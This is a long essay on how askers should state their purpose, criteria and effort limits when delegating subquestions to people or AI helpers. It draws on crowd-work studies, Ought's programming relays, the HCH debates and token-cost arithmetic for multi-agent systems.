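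Having workers write down a guess made almost no difference, even though they earned a bonus for guessing right. Having the requester confirm or correct the guess helped a lot. According to Manam and Quinn, workers often noticed that a task was ambiguous but chose the wrong meaning. When a task asked for the price of an iPhone, some entered it in dollars and others in rupees, probably because each used their own country's currency. Wrong guesses also spread, because later workers saw them as part of the instructions.

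The researchers planted the ambiguities and played the requester themselves, so the figures don't show how often real questions go wrong. The workers also knew nothing about the requester, whereas a surveyor knows what people usually do with bridges. The experiment does show that noticing an ambiguity isn't enough to resolve it, since more than a third of answers were wrong even when the requester was available.

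Most of the planted ambiguities concern success criteria, and a few words would fix them. The requester could have added "in US dollars" to the iPhone task. In another task, the worker has to find a cinema "close" to an airport, and the researchers ask whether that means close on foot or by car. Here a reason might be as useful as a definition, because from "I have three hours between flights" the worker can infer both how far away the cinema can be and that the film has to be short. In another task, the worker has to find a new phone of a certain model for under $100 but isn't told what to do if there isn't one. In another, the worker has to find the price of a "Samsung Chromecast", a product that doesn't exist.

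Adding criteria may not help. Wu and Quinn also ran an experiment in which eight groups of 15 workers extracted information from a picture. Each of seven groups got instructions deliberately written to follow only one piece of advice, and a control group got instructions that followed none. Explaining how the requester would judge the work had no significant effect on accuracy, and it reduced by 45 percentage points the share of workers who accepted the task after seeing it.

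The explanation made the instructions 199 words long, about twice the average of the other versions, and Wu and Quinn think the length put workers off. The groups were so small that the researchers could only have detected a difference in accuracy of about 32 percentage points or more. The content of the advice probably mattered too. The common mistake was forgetting to shorten a web address, and naming a tool for this or giving an example seemed to help more than explaining the rules for rejection. A useful criterion addresses a mistake the answerer is likely to make, while general rules about good work may just give them more to read.

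### Why the asker can state her purpose more easily than her question

Librarians have long thought about this problem, because people bring them questions that don't match what they need. *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe* (Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis, 2025) summarises a well-known account by Robert Taylor from 1968. Taylor pointed out that someone at a reference desk has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know". In what Taylor called question negotiation, the librarian therefore draws out how much the person wants to know and why, instead of taking the opening question at face value.

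The same paper cites another information scientist, Belkin, who distinguished trouble expressing a need from trouble understanding it. He argued that even when people can phrase a question however they like, it usually only approximates what would meet their need. On this view, telling askers to write clearer questions won't solve the problem, because a clear question, like the planner's about the bridge's rating, can still fail to capture what the asker needs.

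She could state her purpose knowing only that she had a crane to move, whereas writing the perfect question would have required the knowledge of bridges she was asking the surveyor for.

Knowing the reason matters more for some questions than others. Freeman and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose jobs involve difficult questions from the public, including doctors, lawyers and four librarians. Guests often ask one of them, a hotel concierge, for the best restaurant on the Las Vegas Strip. She first asks what kind of food they like, because that rules out more restaurants than asking about their budget would. Their question is too broad, but a couple of criteria are enough to narrow it, so she doesn't need to ask why they want to eat out.

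A diabetes nurse got a question she couldn't narrow in this way. A patient whose blood-sugar results had worsened asked, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse knew the question could come from fear of needles, worry about side effects, or trouble paying, and that each called for a different reply. She asked why the patient wanted to know and learned that the main concern was still qualifying for weight-loss medication, which no instruction about format or precision would have told her.

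When someone asks whether it is time to put a pet down, a receptionist at a veterinary clinic asks why. Sometimes the owner hasn't realised that medicine or surgery could solve the problem. This is another case of the XY problem, with much higher stakes than a question about a website plugin.

These are experts' accounts of how they work, and Freeman and colleagues didn't measure whether people left better off. The accounts do provide a plausible rule for deciding what to send. The asker can leave out her reason for asking if every likely reason leads to the same answer, or if a criterion would be enough to show which answer she needs. She needs to include the reason when different reasons would require different answers and she can't list the differences in advance.

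### How far up the tree to go

Most purposes serve a further purpose. The planner wants the bridge's rating so that she can choose a route for a crane. The crane has to reach a building site, and someone wants the building for reasons of their own. The planner has to stop explaining at some point, or she will give the surveyor irrelevant material, such as the plans for the building.

A military commander's orders usually include a short statement of intent, which explains what the operation is for and what result the commander wants, so that subordinates can adapt if the plan no longer fits the situation. US Army doctrine expects subordinates to understand the intent of both their immediate superior and the commander two levels above them.

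The mechanic's case shows why one level of purpose might be too few, though a rule in a manual isn't evidence that two is the right number. The planner asks him how to remove the crane's counterweight. One level up, she wants a lighter crane, which he could have guessed. Two levels up, she wants to get the crane across a bridge with a 20-tonne limit, and he can see at once that a 32-tonne crane won't be allowed over. Three levels up, she wants the crane at the site, and he might suggest the detour.

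One level would have been enough for the surveyor, because the choice between the bridge and the detour is directly above the question about the rating. The number of levels depends on how far the asker has already committed to a particular approach. She could go up until she reaches a choice she can still make, and leave out everything above it. The surveyor needs to know that the alternative is a detour, but not what the building is for.

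### A brief for the surveyor

A minimal brief for an isolated answerer could have five parts: the decision at stake, the threshold that would change it, the form of the answer, the effort allowed, and what to do if the question looks wrong. Here is the planner's question rewritten in this way:

> We need to move a 40-tonne crane tomorrow, either over the old bridge or by the detour. Will the bridge carry it? We'll cross only if you are more than 94% sure. Please answer yes or no, and give the lowest limit in force tomorrow, in tonnes, with its source. Spend up to fifteen minutes, and stop if you find anything that rules the bridge out. If we're asking the wrong question, tell us what we should have asked.

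This takes 80 words, while the original question took six. The evidence for the five parts varies a good deal:

| Part of the brief | In the crane example | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|
| The decision at stake | Bridge or detour, with a 40-tonne crane, tomorrow | Radiologists do better with clinical information, but most of the studies mix the purpose with other facts or name the finding wanted |
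| The threshold | More than 94% sure | Inferred from van Rooy's measure of what an answer is worth, with no direct test |
| The form of the answer | Yes or no, with the lowest limit in metric tonnes and its source | Crowd workers guess wrongly when instructions leave out details such as the currency |
| The effort allowed | Fifteen minutes, or less if something rules the bridge out | Anthropic limits its helpers' effort in practice, but gives no figures for the effect |
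| What to do if the question looks wrong | Tell the planner what she should have asked | Experts describe doing this, and some radiologists' reports got worse when the request was wrong |

If the planner sends the threshold, she doesn't have to explain her finances. The costs of the detour and of a collapse affect her choice only through their ratio, which the 94% already reflects. If both costs were ten times as high, the threshold would be the same. The surveyor can also use the threshold to judge whether he has enough evidence. If he has seen only the original drawings, he probably can't be 94% sure that the bridge is safe, so he has a reason to contact the county. All this depends on the surveyor being good at judging how sure he is. A planner who doubts that, or who can't put a number on her own threshold, could write "if there's any real doubt, we'll take the detour".

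Knowing the threshold can also shorten the work. If the surveyor finds the notice with the 20-tonne limit first, he can stop without looking up the design rating. If he finds that the county has just approved the bridge for 70-tonne vehicles, he needn't work out whether the exact figure is 71 or 74. If he had been asked only for the rating, he couldn't tell that those extra tonnes didn't matter.

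Some parts overlap, and an asker who is short on space could leave most of them out. The first sentence of the brief is probably the most useful, because it also covers restrictions the planner hasn't listed.

The last part, the invitation to object, is there for mistakes that the planner can't foresee, but it is of little use without the others. The mechanic can't tell that removing the counterweight is pointless unless he knows about the bridge and its limit. Without the invitation, though, someone who does see the mistake may answer the question anyway, because that is what the asker wanted.

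None of the studies compares a brief like this with a shorter one, so we don't know whether all five parts are worth including for an ordinary question. Some questions, like the one about ten shuffles, need no brief because the answer is the same whoever asks. The planner can check whether her question is one of these by imagining someone else sending the surveyor the same six words. The engineer with the new girder would have been happy with "44 tonnes", so the planner needs to tell the surveyor about the crane.

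## What it costs to write the purpose down

The planner's brief is 80 words long and replaces a question of six. If every subquestion in a large problem needed that much explanation, people might spend as much time on briefs as splitting the problem had saved. A brief is worth the time if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of a usable answer without the brief and *p*₁ is the chance with it. *V* is what a usable answer is worth to the asker, and *c* is the cost of writing and reading the brief.

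Finding out whether the bridge will hold is worth 1,800 to the planner. Suppose the surveyor would give a usable answer three times in ten to the bare question and nine times in ten to the brief. The planner should then be willing to spend up to 0.6 × 1,800 = 1,080 on the brief. If her time and the surveyor's each cost 60 an hour, five minutes of writing and one minute of reading cost 6. Both chances are guesses, but they could be far off without changing her decision, because the brief covers its cost if it raises the chance of a usable answer by a third of a percentage point.

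The rule values an unusable answer at zero, which is correct for the answer "above 30 tonnes". If a planner assumes silence means there is no problem, telling the surveyor about the crane is worth 4,700, so her limit is 0.6 × 4,700 = 2,820.

A brief is harder to justify for a small question. Suppose a firm breaks a decision worth 1,800 into 340 subquestions that contribute equally. A usable answer to each is worth about 5.30, so a brief with the same effect may cost no more than 3.20. That pays for just over three minutes of writing and reading, so the six-minute brief loses money. But real problems rarely divide so evenly. One missing temporary limit can ruin the whole decision, and an asker who can tell which subquestions carry that risk can save her longer briefs for them.

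### A tree with 340 subquestions

A tree in which every question has four subquestions, down to four levels, contains 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 of them. If each is 30 tokens long, the subquestions come to 10,200 tokens altogether. The cost of adding context depends heavily on what the asker adds:

| What each answerer gets besides the subquestion | Tokens added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10,200 |
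| A 40-token brief | 13,600 | 23,800 |
| Every question above it in the tree | 37,560 | 47,760 |
| A 5,000-token history of the work so far | 1,700,000 | 1,710,200 |

These figures are illustrative, with lengths chosen for easy arithmetic. The third row comes from counting the questions above each subquestion. The four subquestions at the first level have only the original question above them, while each of the 256 at the bottom has four questions above it. In total, the answerers receive 1,252 extra copies of questions, at 30 tokens each.

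The short brief adds little to the total work, even though it more than doubles the text that the askers send. If each answerer also uses 2,000 tokens to read sources and think, the whole job takes about 690,000 tokens before anyone adds a brief. The 40-token briefs then add 2%, the chains of questions add a little over 5%, and the histories add nearly 250%. Sending the full history therefore brings back the overhead that splitting the work was meant to remove.

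In deeper trees, the chain of questions takes too long to read. An answerer who can spend one minute reading, at 250 words a minute, can read about eleven questions of this length, so the chain no longer fits below the tenth level. Allowing fifteen minutes moves the limit to somewhere past the 160th level. HCH has no bottom level, so the chain eventually becomes too long for any fixed reading time.

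Askers can keep the length constant by summarising the chain at each level, but each summary loses some of it. If every summary keeps 90% of what the asker above wanted to convey, 66% is left after four levels (0.9⁴) and 35% after ten. The 90% is another assumption, and a good summary would drop the least important parts first. Askers can also avoid some of the loss by stopping the chain at the nearest choice that is still open.

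Information also gets lost on the way back up, and *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* tries to compare this loss with the loss from misunderstood briefs. When a search returned a single result, a research agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time. If each extra level of summarising keeps that share of the findings, one extra level keeps 57% of what a single agent would have kept, two keep 33%, and three keep 19%. The paper's main estimate is that about one in sixteen briefs is misunderstood, which would lower the figure for one extra level from 57.1% to 53.6%.

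On those numbers, perfect briefs would recover only three or four percentage points, while better reports could recover more than forty. The 57% is a weak basis for that comparison, because an agent that ignores an irrelevant search result loses nothing of value. The two losses may also share a cause, since a helper that is told what decision the lead model has to make can better judge which findings belong in the report.

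### What splitting saves

The work of writing a brief also has to be weighed against the work that splitting the task avoids. A single model working through a long task rereads its whole history each time it acts. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) explains that this history grows steadily with each tool call, so the total text the model reads grows with the square of the number of calls. In the system it describes, the helpers avoid this because each one gets a concise task description and replies in a single turn.

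Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. A single model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, or 210,000 in total. Four helpers that take five steps each read 60,000 in total, which saves 150,000. Each helper has to read its brief again at every step, so a 300-token brief adds 6,000 tokens over the 20 steps. Giving each helper a 5,000-token history instead adds 100,000, or two-thirds of the saving, and a 7,500-token history uses up all of it. This leaves out whatever the lead model reads and writes, so the real limit would be lower.

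Splitting a task also saves less with real agents than the simple model predicts. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* finds that doubling the number of rounds multiplied a single agent's token bill by about 2.6, rather than the predicted 4. It calculates that, on the same budget, a team with one extra level delivers more than a single agent only when the task involves at least 403 separate findings. Most everyday delegations are far smaller.

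On a fixed budget, explanation competes with thinking. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for systems in which *K* agents exchange messages over *T* rounds. They share a budget of *B* tokens, and each agent has an overhead *C* for such things as role descriptions and message histories:

*B*(effective) = max(0, (*B* − Σ*C*) / (*K* × *T*))

With a total budget of 20,000 tokens and an overhead of 2,000 per agent, a single agent has 18,000 tokens left for thinking. Four agents talking for three rounds have 1,000 each per turn. Giving each of them a 40-token brief reduces this to 987, and a 3,000-token history for each would leave none. *PACE* also cites a finding by Tran and Kiela that single agents do at least as well as groups of debating agents when both use the same number of thinking tokens.

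Researchers who try to make teams of agents cheaper have often counted only the tokens in messages between agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead counts everything each agent reads at each call, because that is closer to what a user pays for. A 300-token brief to a helper that takes five steps adds 300 tokens of messages but 1,500 tokens of reading, because the helper rereads the brief at each step. A method that removes messages but lengthens the remaining prompts can therefore appear to save money while increasing the bill.

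In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 either write a small piece of code itself or delegate the job to a much smaller model, then checked the result with hidden tests. In the first study, Opus passed all 15 trials when it worked alone, while two ways of delegating passed 12 and 14 out of 15. In a second study, which had stricter rules about the form of the smaller model's reply, direct work passed 45 out of 45 and delegation passed 12 out of 45.

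Direct work also cost less per success in both studies, even though Jain counted only the large model's tokens and treated the small model as free. On these tasks, Opus apparently used more tokens explaining, inspecting and applying a helper's code than it would have used writing the code itself. One engineer chose the tasks and ran the trials, and his totals don't show how much of the extra cost came from writing the instructions. By the break-even rule, the best choice for a small task may be to do it directly rather than write a brief of any length.

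Badly chosen criteria can also cause working code to be rejected. Jain rechecked 36 pieces of code that the system had rejected only because the helper had removed the leading underscore from parameter names. When he ignored the naming rule, 19 passed the hidden tests without any other change.

Products that use teams of models, such as Anthropic's with its fifteenfold use of tokens, are worthwhile only when the answers justify the expense. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a case of what economists call transaction costs, the overhead of negotiating with someone, monitoring them and coping with uncertainty about what they will do. They think monitoring an AI agent on a high-stakes task could cost so much that a human would be cheaper.

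### Ten minutes at a time

Ought saw how reading takes up time in the autumn of 2018, when it had people write programs in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player got the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor, and worked for ten minutes. A new player who had seen none of this work then took over for ten minutes, and the relay went on until someone found the right answer.

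The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so a single person with the same total time might have solved many of them. But the time was spread unevenly across relays. Fifteen had five players or fewer, and some of those may have stopped too early.

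Players spent much of their ten-minute turns catching up. One player described opening a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, this player needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes, and passed the document on without adding anything. Players began to label their notes with brackets and strikethrough to show later readers what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on the problem. The longest relay had 41 players, and the later ones all inherited a program with a mistake in one line that nobody found in ten minutes.

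Short turns make this much worse. If catching up takes eight minutes, a player with a ten-minute turn has 20% of it left, and a player with a thirty-minute turn has 73%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted before anyone played that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns.

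The player who ran out of time reading did best when the notes set out a specific next step. On a problem about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. That request worked because it included the one criterion that mattered, speed, without which the player might have written a correct test that was too slow to use.

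Unlike people working in a tree of isolated subquestions, every player in the relay could read the original problem, so nobody lacked the purpose. The history of the work took up the players' time, and it is also by far the largest item in the tree arithmetic. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to send histories to people who have only ten minutes, but almost no evidence about sending a sentence of purpose.

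Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on this kind of problem. It hadn't rigorously compared them with people working alone, and it thought players might improve with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the trouble.

### The lawyer and the business owner

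The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the result was predictable. In 2022 he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how bad people are at dividing up thinking. He called this a deliberately one-sided rant that gave his intuitions, not his considered view. Still, it includes a specific reason to expect briefs to fail, which is that expertise and "having a use-case" are hard to separate.

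Wentworth's main example is a business owner who needs a contract. She has a rough idea of what she wants but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was an expert in contract law. He expects the same when a product designer who can't code works with an engineer, and when a customer relies on a mortgage salesman, even a well-intentioned one. He has seen both of these cases himself. He argues that people have had every reason to solve this problem for centuries, and nobody has found a good general solution.

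Wentworth was responding to Ajeya Cotra's proposal for experiments called sandwiching. In these experiments, a person with a problem but no expertise works with a model that has the expertise, to test whether together they can match a human expert. Cotra considered it an open question how well this would go, but Wentworth thought the experience of lawyers and engineers had already answered it.

The planner and the surveyor are in the same position as the owner and the lawyer, except that the planner's purpose fits in a sentence and the owner's may not. A good contract might depend on which customers pay late, which supplier she may want to drop next year, and how she would feel about suing a friend. She doesn't know which of these facts matter in law, and the lawyer doesn't know which of them apply to her business. So in the break-even rule, either *c* is high because she has to describe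 the whole business, or the rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is small because she leaves out the facts that matter. Wentworth's argument is stronger the more purposes resemble the owner's rather than the planner's, and nobody has counted how many do.

His comparison also sets a high standard. Most business owners aren't experts in contract law, and they hire lawyers because they get a better contract than they could write themselves. A brief can likewise be worth sending even if the pair does worse than a single expert who has all the knowledge. But the higher standard matters for AI oversight, since a developer who gets better answers from a model that works on the whole problem has a reason not to split problems up.

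A researcher who had designed hardware agreed with Wentworth. He said that people on a team of ten have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. The best fix for a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. Someone who was told only about a problem with a chip can't notice that the users don't need quite what everyone had assumed, even though that might lead to the best fix.

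Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, doubted that lessons from companies apply to HCH. Employees have different interests, whereas copies of one person want the same things. HCH also has practically unlimited labour, so it can afford as much coordination as it needs. He pointed out that economists' explanations of why firms exist depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most transaction costs in those theories would vanish, and it would be hard to say why people don't all work as independent contractors. (He was sceptical about HCH too, partly for other reasons.)

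Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty is a lack of information, which remains even when everybody wants the same thing. Someone else in the discussion supported him with an example from early in the pandemic. Housemates who trusted one another completely spent hours each week negotiating which risks each could take. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that anyone could take any risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid.

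The example supports Wentworth, since the housemates had little conflict and coordination still took them a lot of effort. But it also shows that a brief can sometimes be very short. From the price, each housemate could tell how much their risks mattered to the others without anyone having to describe their health or plans, much as the surveyor can learn what he needs to know about the planner's finances from the 94% threshold. Setting the price took some work, but they could then use it for every decision.

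Wei Dai accepted the example but thought that detailed, demanding work wasn't necessarily a problem for an infinite tree of free labour. That may be a fair defence of HCH as an ideal, but it doesn't help anyone who pays for tokens.

Another reader of the argument took the opposite view from Wentworth's. He said the benefits of splitting work must often outweigh the overhead, because groups clearly achieve things that individuals can't, and the price that Y Combinator start-ups eventually fetch rises roughly in line with their number of employees. The start-up prices are weak evidence, because a company that is doing well can afford to hire more people.

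Wentworth also cited the relay, based on what a participant had told him. In his account, the turns lasted what he thought was about five minutes, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the problem alone. Ought's write-up gives ten minutes and doesn't mention a lone solver. It describes one problem on which players quickly built on each other's work to reach the right answer, and another on which seven people made significant progress without finishing. Wentworth thought the two accounts basically matched, and they do agree that the relays went badly. But he concluded that the players had completely failed to split up the problems, which is a much stronger claim than Ought was willing to make.

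### Criteria that the asker doesn't have yet

An asker can put only the criteria she knows into a brief, and people often discover their criteria by looking at answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners experienced in building software on language models. The practitioners were asked to write tests for the output of a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They marked the model's answers as good or bad, and could write their own criteria or edit ones GPT-4 suggested.

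Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they worked. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first insisted that every entity be a proper noun, but later wanted this only for most entities. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name Nike, and became unsure whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

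A written criterion could also hide a disagreement. All nine participants wanted a rule against hashtags. One meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from #Nike at all, while another would accept Nike without the symbol. The software gave both the same test, which only checked for the symbol.

The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle their criteria before judging answers, and they doubt that more time would have helped. Nine people spending up to 40 minutes on one task is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The researchers also chose the task, so the participants presumably had no use for the entities. Someone counting how often customers mention each brand would probably have known immediately that Nike should be on the list. Some of the drift may therefore have come from the participants' lack of a purpose.

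Later studies found similar changes, though sometimes only a few. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people used a language model to score large sets of records. One participant, whose criteria included blood loss, added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. But only a few participants added anything at this stage, and nearly all thought the criteria the software had drawn up from the records were complete. *iRULER* (2026) reports that people found logical flaws in their own marking schemes when they applied them to real writing.

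*DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds the idea into a model of how people use AI assistants. The simulated user starts with a general direction and can state a specific wish only after the assistant offers something close to it. The researchers assumed this and did not measure it. They also assumed that a user who has discovered a wish never gives it up, so the model leaves out people who change their minds.

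Some parts of a person's standard seem to last longer than others. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, and its two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. An individual's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise.

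Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to match each researcher's first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored higher, but the improvement disappeared when the team corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. The researchers continued to give qualities such as originality and feasibility about the same relative importance. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by less than half a point, which could be chance, so the study is better evidence that ratings are noisy than that standards shift in a particular direction. For someone writing a brief, it suggests that a priority such as "originality matters more than polish" is more likely to hold next month than a cutoff such as "send me anything you would rate above seven".

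Drift changes when it makes sense to write a brief. If the asker revises her criteria after seeing the first answers, some of the time she spent on the original ones is wasted, along with some of the work done to meet them. In the tree with 340 subquestions, a new criterion for one of the four questions at the top could mean repeating that question and the 84 below it, while a new criterion for a question at the bottom means repeating only that question. An asker who isn't sure what she wants could write a short brief for one branch and see what comes back before briefing the other three. This would take longer, because the four branches could no longer all run at once.

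The planner's criteria might well drift in this way. After the surveyor's first reply, she might realise that she also needs to know the bridge's width or closing time. Her purpose would stay the same, because the crane still weighs 40 tonnes and still has to arrive tomorrow. That is a reason to state the purpose in the first sentence of a brief, even when a list of criteria would be just as short.

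### What both sides already know

The surveyor would have needed less explanation if he had worked for the haulage firm. He would have assumed any question about a bridge concerned a heavy vehicle, and the planner could have added only "40 tonnes, tomorrow" to her six words. This shared background makes every brief easier to write, and the AI systems that split up questions can have a lot of it.

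Shah replied to Wentworth that when one model fills every position in a tree, its developers can work out detailed conventions once and every copy will follow them. In a human organisation, every new employee has to learn the conventions separately, so the total effort rises with the number of people. For the same effort, a team of copies can have much more elaborate conventions than a company can. Wentworth accepted this argument, but he thought that if so much depended on it, it should have a bigger place in the proposals and someone should test it on people soon.

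The saving can be large. Suppose a team spends 100 hours writing a guide to answering subquestions, and a model trained on it answers a million of them. That is about a third of a second of writing time per subquestion. If the model instead has to read the guide each time, a 10,000-token guide would add 3.4 million tokens to the tree with 340 subquestions, twice as many as the 5,000-token histories.

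William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, described something like this guide when arguing about whether HCH would be safe. In his version, a team of specialists studies how to break down questions, tests its methods on people, and writes a manual. The person answering knows the manual thoroughly, and the team checks the quality of the work. People tend to picture HCH instead as a crowd of strangers hired through Mechanical Turk, each of whom sees one question and answers it with common sense. Saunders thought that picture left out most of what might make the system trustworthy.

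Saunders was writing about safety, but his manual would also supply many of the success criteria that strangers have to guess. It could require everyone to give weights in metric tonnes, name a source, and mention temporary restrictions whenever someone asks about a permanent one. The last instruction would have saved the planner's crane, and the surveyor could have followed it without knowing about the crane. One reader worried that each person would understand words slightly differently and that the errors would build up as messages passed from one person to the next. Saunders thought definitions and examples in the manual could deal with this.

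Wei Dai raised a harder objection. Part of HCH's appeal was that people's good sense would deal with problems the designers hadn't foreseen, but the more the answers depend on a manual, the more the designers have to foresee. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that a person with a manual can still cope with problems such as a misspelled question.

The same limit applies to the effort of writing briefs. A manual, or training on the same tasks, can cover what is true of most questions about bridges, but not this week's crane. Shared background therefore reduces the work of stating success criteria more than the work of stating the purpose, and the planner still has to write mostly what applies only to her.

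Shah's forecast for the relay was pessimistic partly because he expected trouble explaining a solution even to a copy of himself who didn't already know it. To one of the players, taking over a stranger's half-finished problem felt much like returning to their own project after a break, since the effort in both cases depended on whether someone had written down what to do next.

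## Ways to recover the purpose without writing it all out

The surveyor can't learn about this week's crane from a manual, but he may still find out about it if the planner doesn't mention it. He could ask her why she wants the rating, look up the question she was working on, or work out her reason from the way she asked. The software could also send him a copy of everything she has read and written so far.

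### Asking back

In the original HCH, each person receives one question and sends one reply. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which people can send follow-up messages. In Ought's account of how this could work, the software saves each answerer's state after every message. When the planner asks for the bridge's rating, she gets back "44 tonnes" and a pointer to the surveyor as he was after replying. She can send her next message to that version of him, or to an earlier version that hasn't seen her question. She can also include a pointer to herself in a message, so that the surveyor can ask her why she wants to know.

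The saved versions never change, so the surveyor's question goes to a copy of the planner while the planner herself is still waiting for the rating. The question might make the copy realise that the planner should have asked about the current limit, but she won't find out unless the surveyor tells her in his reply.

Developers can save and copy a language model's state, but not a person's. For trials with people, Ought suggested having a different person handle each message and catch up from the written record. The surveyor's question might then go to someone who has never spoken to the planner. If the planner knew about the crane but didn't write it down, her stand-in can't tell the surveyor.

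Follow-up messages can also undo the division of the problem. If the planner can keep going back to the same surveyor, she may find it easiest to hand him the whole problem. One helper would then do most of the thinking, and the reasoning would no longer be in short, separate steps that are easy to inspect. A limit of one or two follow-ups per question would prevent this while still letting her explain about a crane.

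The planner can start the clarification too. Aaronson and Carroll (1987), in *The answer is in the question*, transcribed 30 conversations between computer help-desk consultants and their clients. The consultants often changed their advice after a "verification request", a question from the client that already contains part of an answer. The planner could make one by replying to "44 tonnes" with "So a 40-tonne crane can cross tomorrow?" The surveyor would then know what she wants to do and what she has concluded from his answer, and could correct her if he knows about the temporary limit.

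This works even if neither of them suspects that anything is missing, because the planner only has to say what she is about to do. But she has to get in touch again after receiving an answer that seems complete. The study also covers only computer advice, and a consultant who changes his advice hasn't necessarily improved it.

Waiting for the asker to settle an ambiguity clearly helped Manam and Quinn's crowd workers, but language models may have more trouble using information that arrives late. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. They cut each instruction into pieces and had a second model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

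In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. A model that answers after learning only the hourly rate and the target will say three hours. When it learns about the melting, it should change its answer to five.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once, even though they could keep trying until the user had revealed everything. They often committed to a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. Two models trained to reason at length before replying did no better. The researchers also tested two models with instructions split into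 just two messages, and both had trouble.

For two of the models, Laban and colleagues also tried repeating what the user had already said. These are average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks:

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
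| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, with every piece repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second row shows that the new wording did little harm. Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, probably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. A planner whose surveyor is a language model may therefore do better by sending the original question and the clarification to a fresh copy in a single message. Ought's saved versions make this easy, since she can go back to the surveyor as he was before she wrote to him. However, the fresh copy has to repeat any useful work.

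These results cover conversations in which information arrives late, whether or not the model asks for it. The models often asked clarifying questions, but the researchers didn't instruct them to, and a model that asks before answering has no earlier wrong answer of its own to rely on. The first message always gave the general goal, so most of what arrived late was criteria and facts. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle late information better.

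A surveyor who can ask questions still has to realise he needs to. When Cemri and colleagues counted failures to ask for clarification, they couldn't include cases where the question looked complete even to the labeller.

### Looking it up

Ought's pointers, which can hold large objects such as novels, could also hold the purpose. The planner puts her reasons in square brackets, and the surveyor sees a short tag in place of the text. He can open the tag, ignore it, or pass it to someone else without reading it. Only answerers who want the purpose spend time reading it.

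A closed tag also lets software keep reusing answers, which it often can't do when askers write different reasons into their questions. If someone answers without opening the tag, the software can reuse that answer for any question that differs only in the tag's contents. Suppose the engineer considering a new girder asks for the bridge's rating, and the surveyor replies "44 tonnes" without opening the tag. When the planner asks the same question with a tag about her crane, she gets the stored reply at once, without anyone reading about the crane.

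Ought also proposed a command called "reflect", which turns the whole tree of questions and answers into an object that people can inspect. The main aim was to catch failures that come from how the pieces fit together and that nobody can see from their own part of the tree. If the object includes the questions above an answerer's own, they can also use it to find out what their answer is for.

In Ought's example, an answerer doesn't know which unit to use. Suppose the surveyor is in that position, with drawings that give the rating as 44 American short tons. He runs "reflect" and asks a subquestion, "Which unit would be most useful to the person who asked me?" A helper opens the tree, sees that the planner has the crane's weight in metric tonnes, and replies "Metric tonnes." The surveyor converts the figure and reports 39.9 metric tonnes, and the planner sends her 40-tonne crane by the detour.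 The extra subquestion could take up to fifteen minutes of the helper's time but none of the planner's.

The helper now knows about the crane, but the surveyor still doesn't. If the county has also posted a temporary limit, the surveyor has no more reason to mention it than before. His question about units has lost its purpose, much as the planner's question about the rating did. He would have learned more by asking, "What is the person who asked me trying to decide?"

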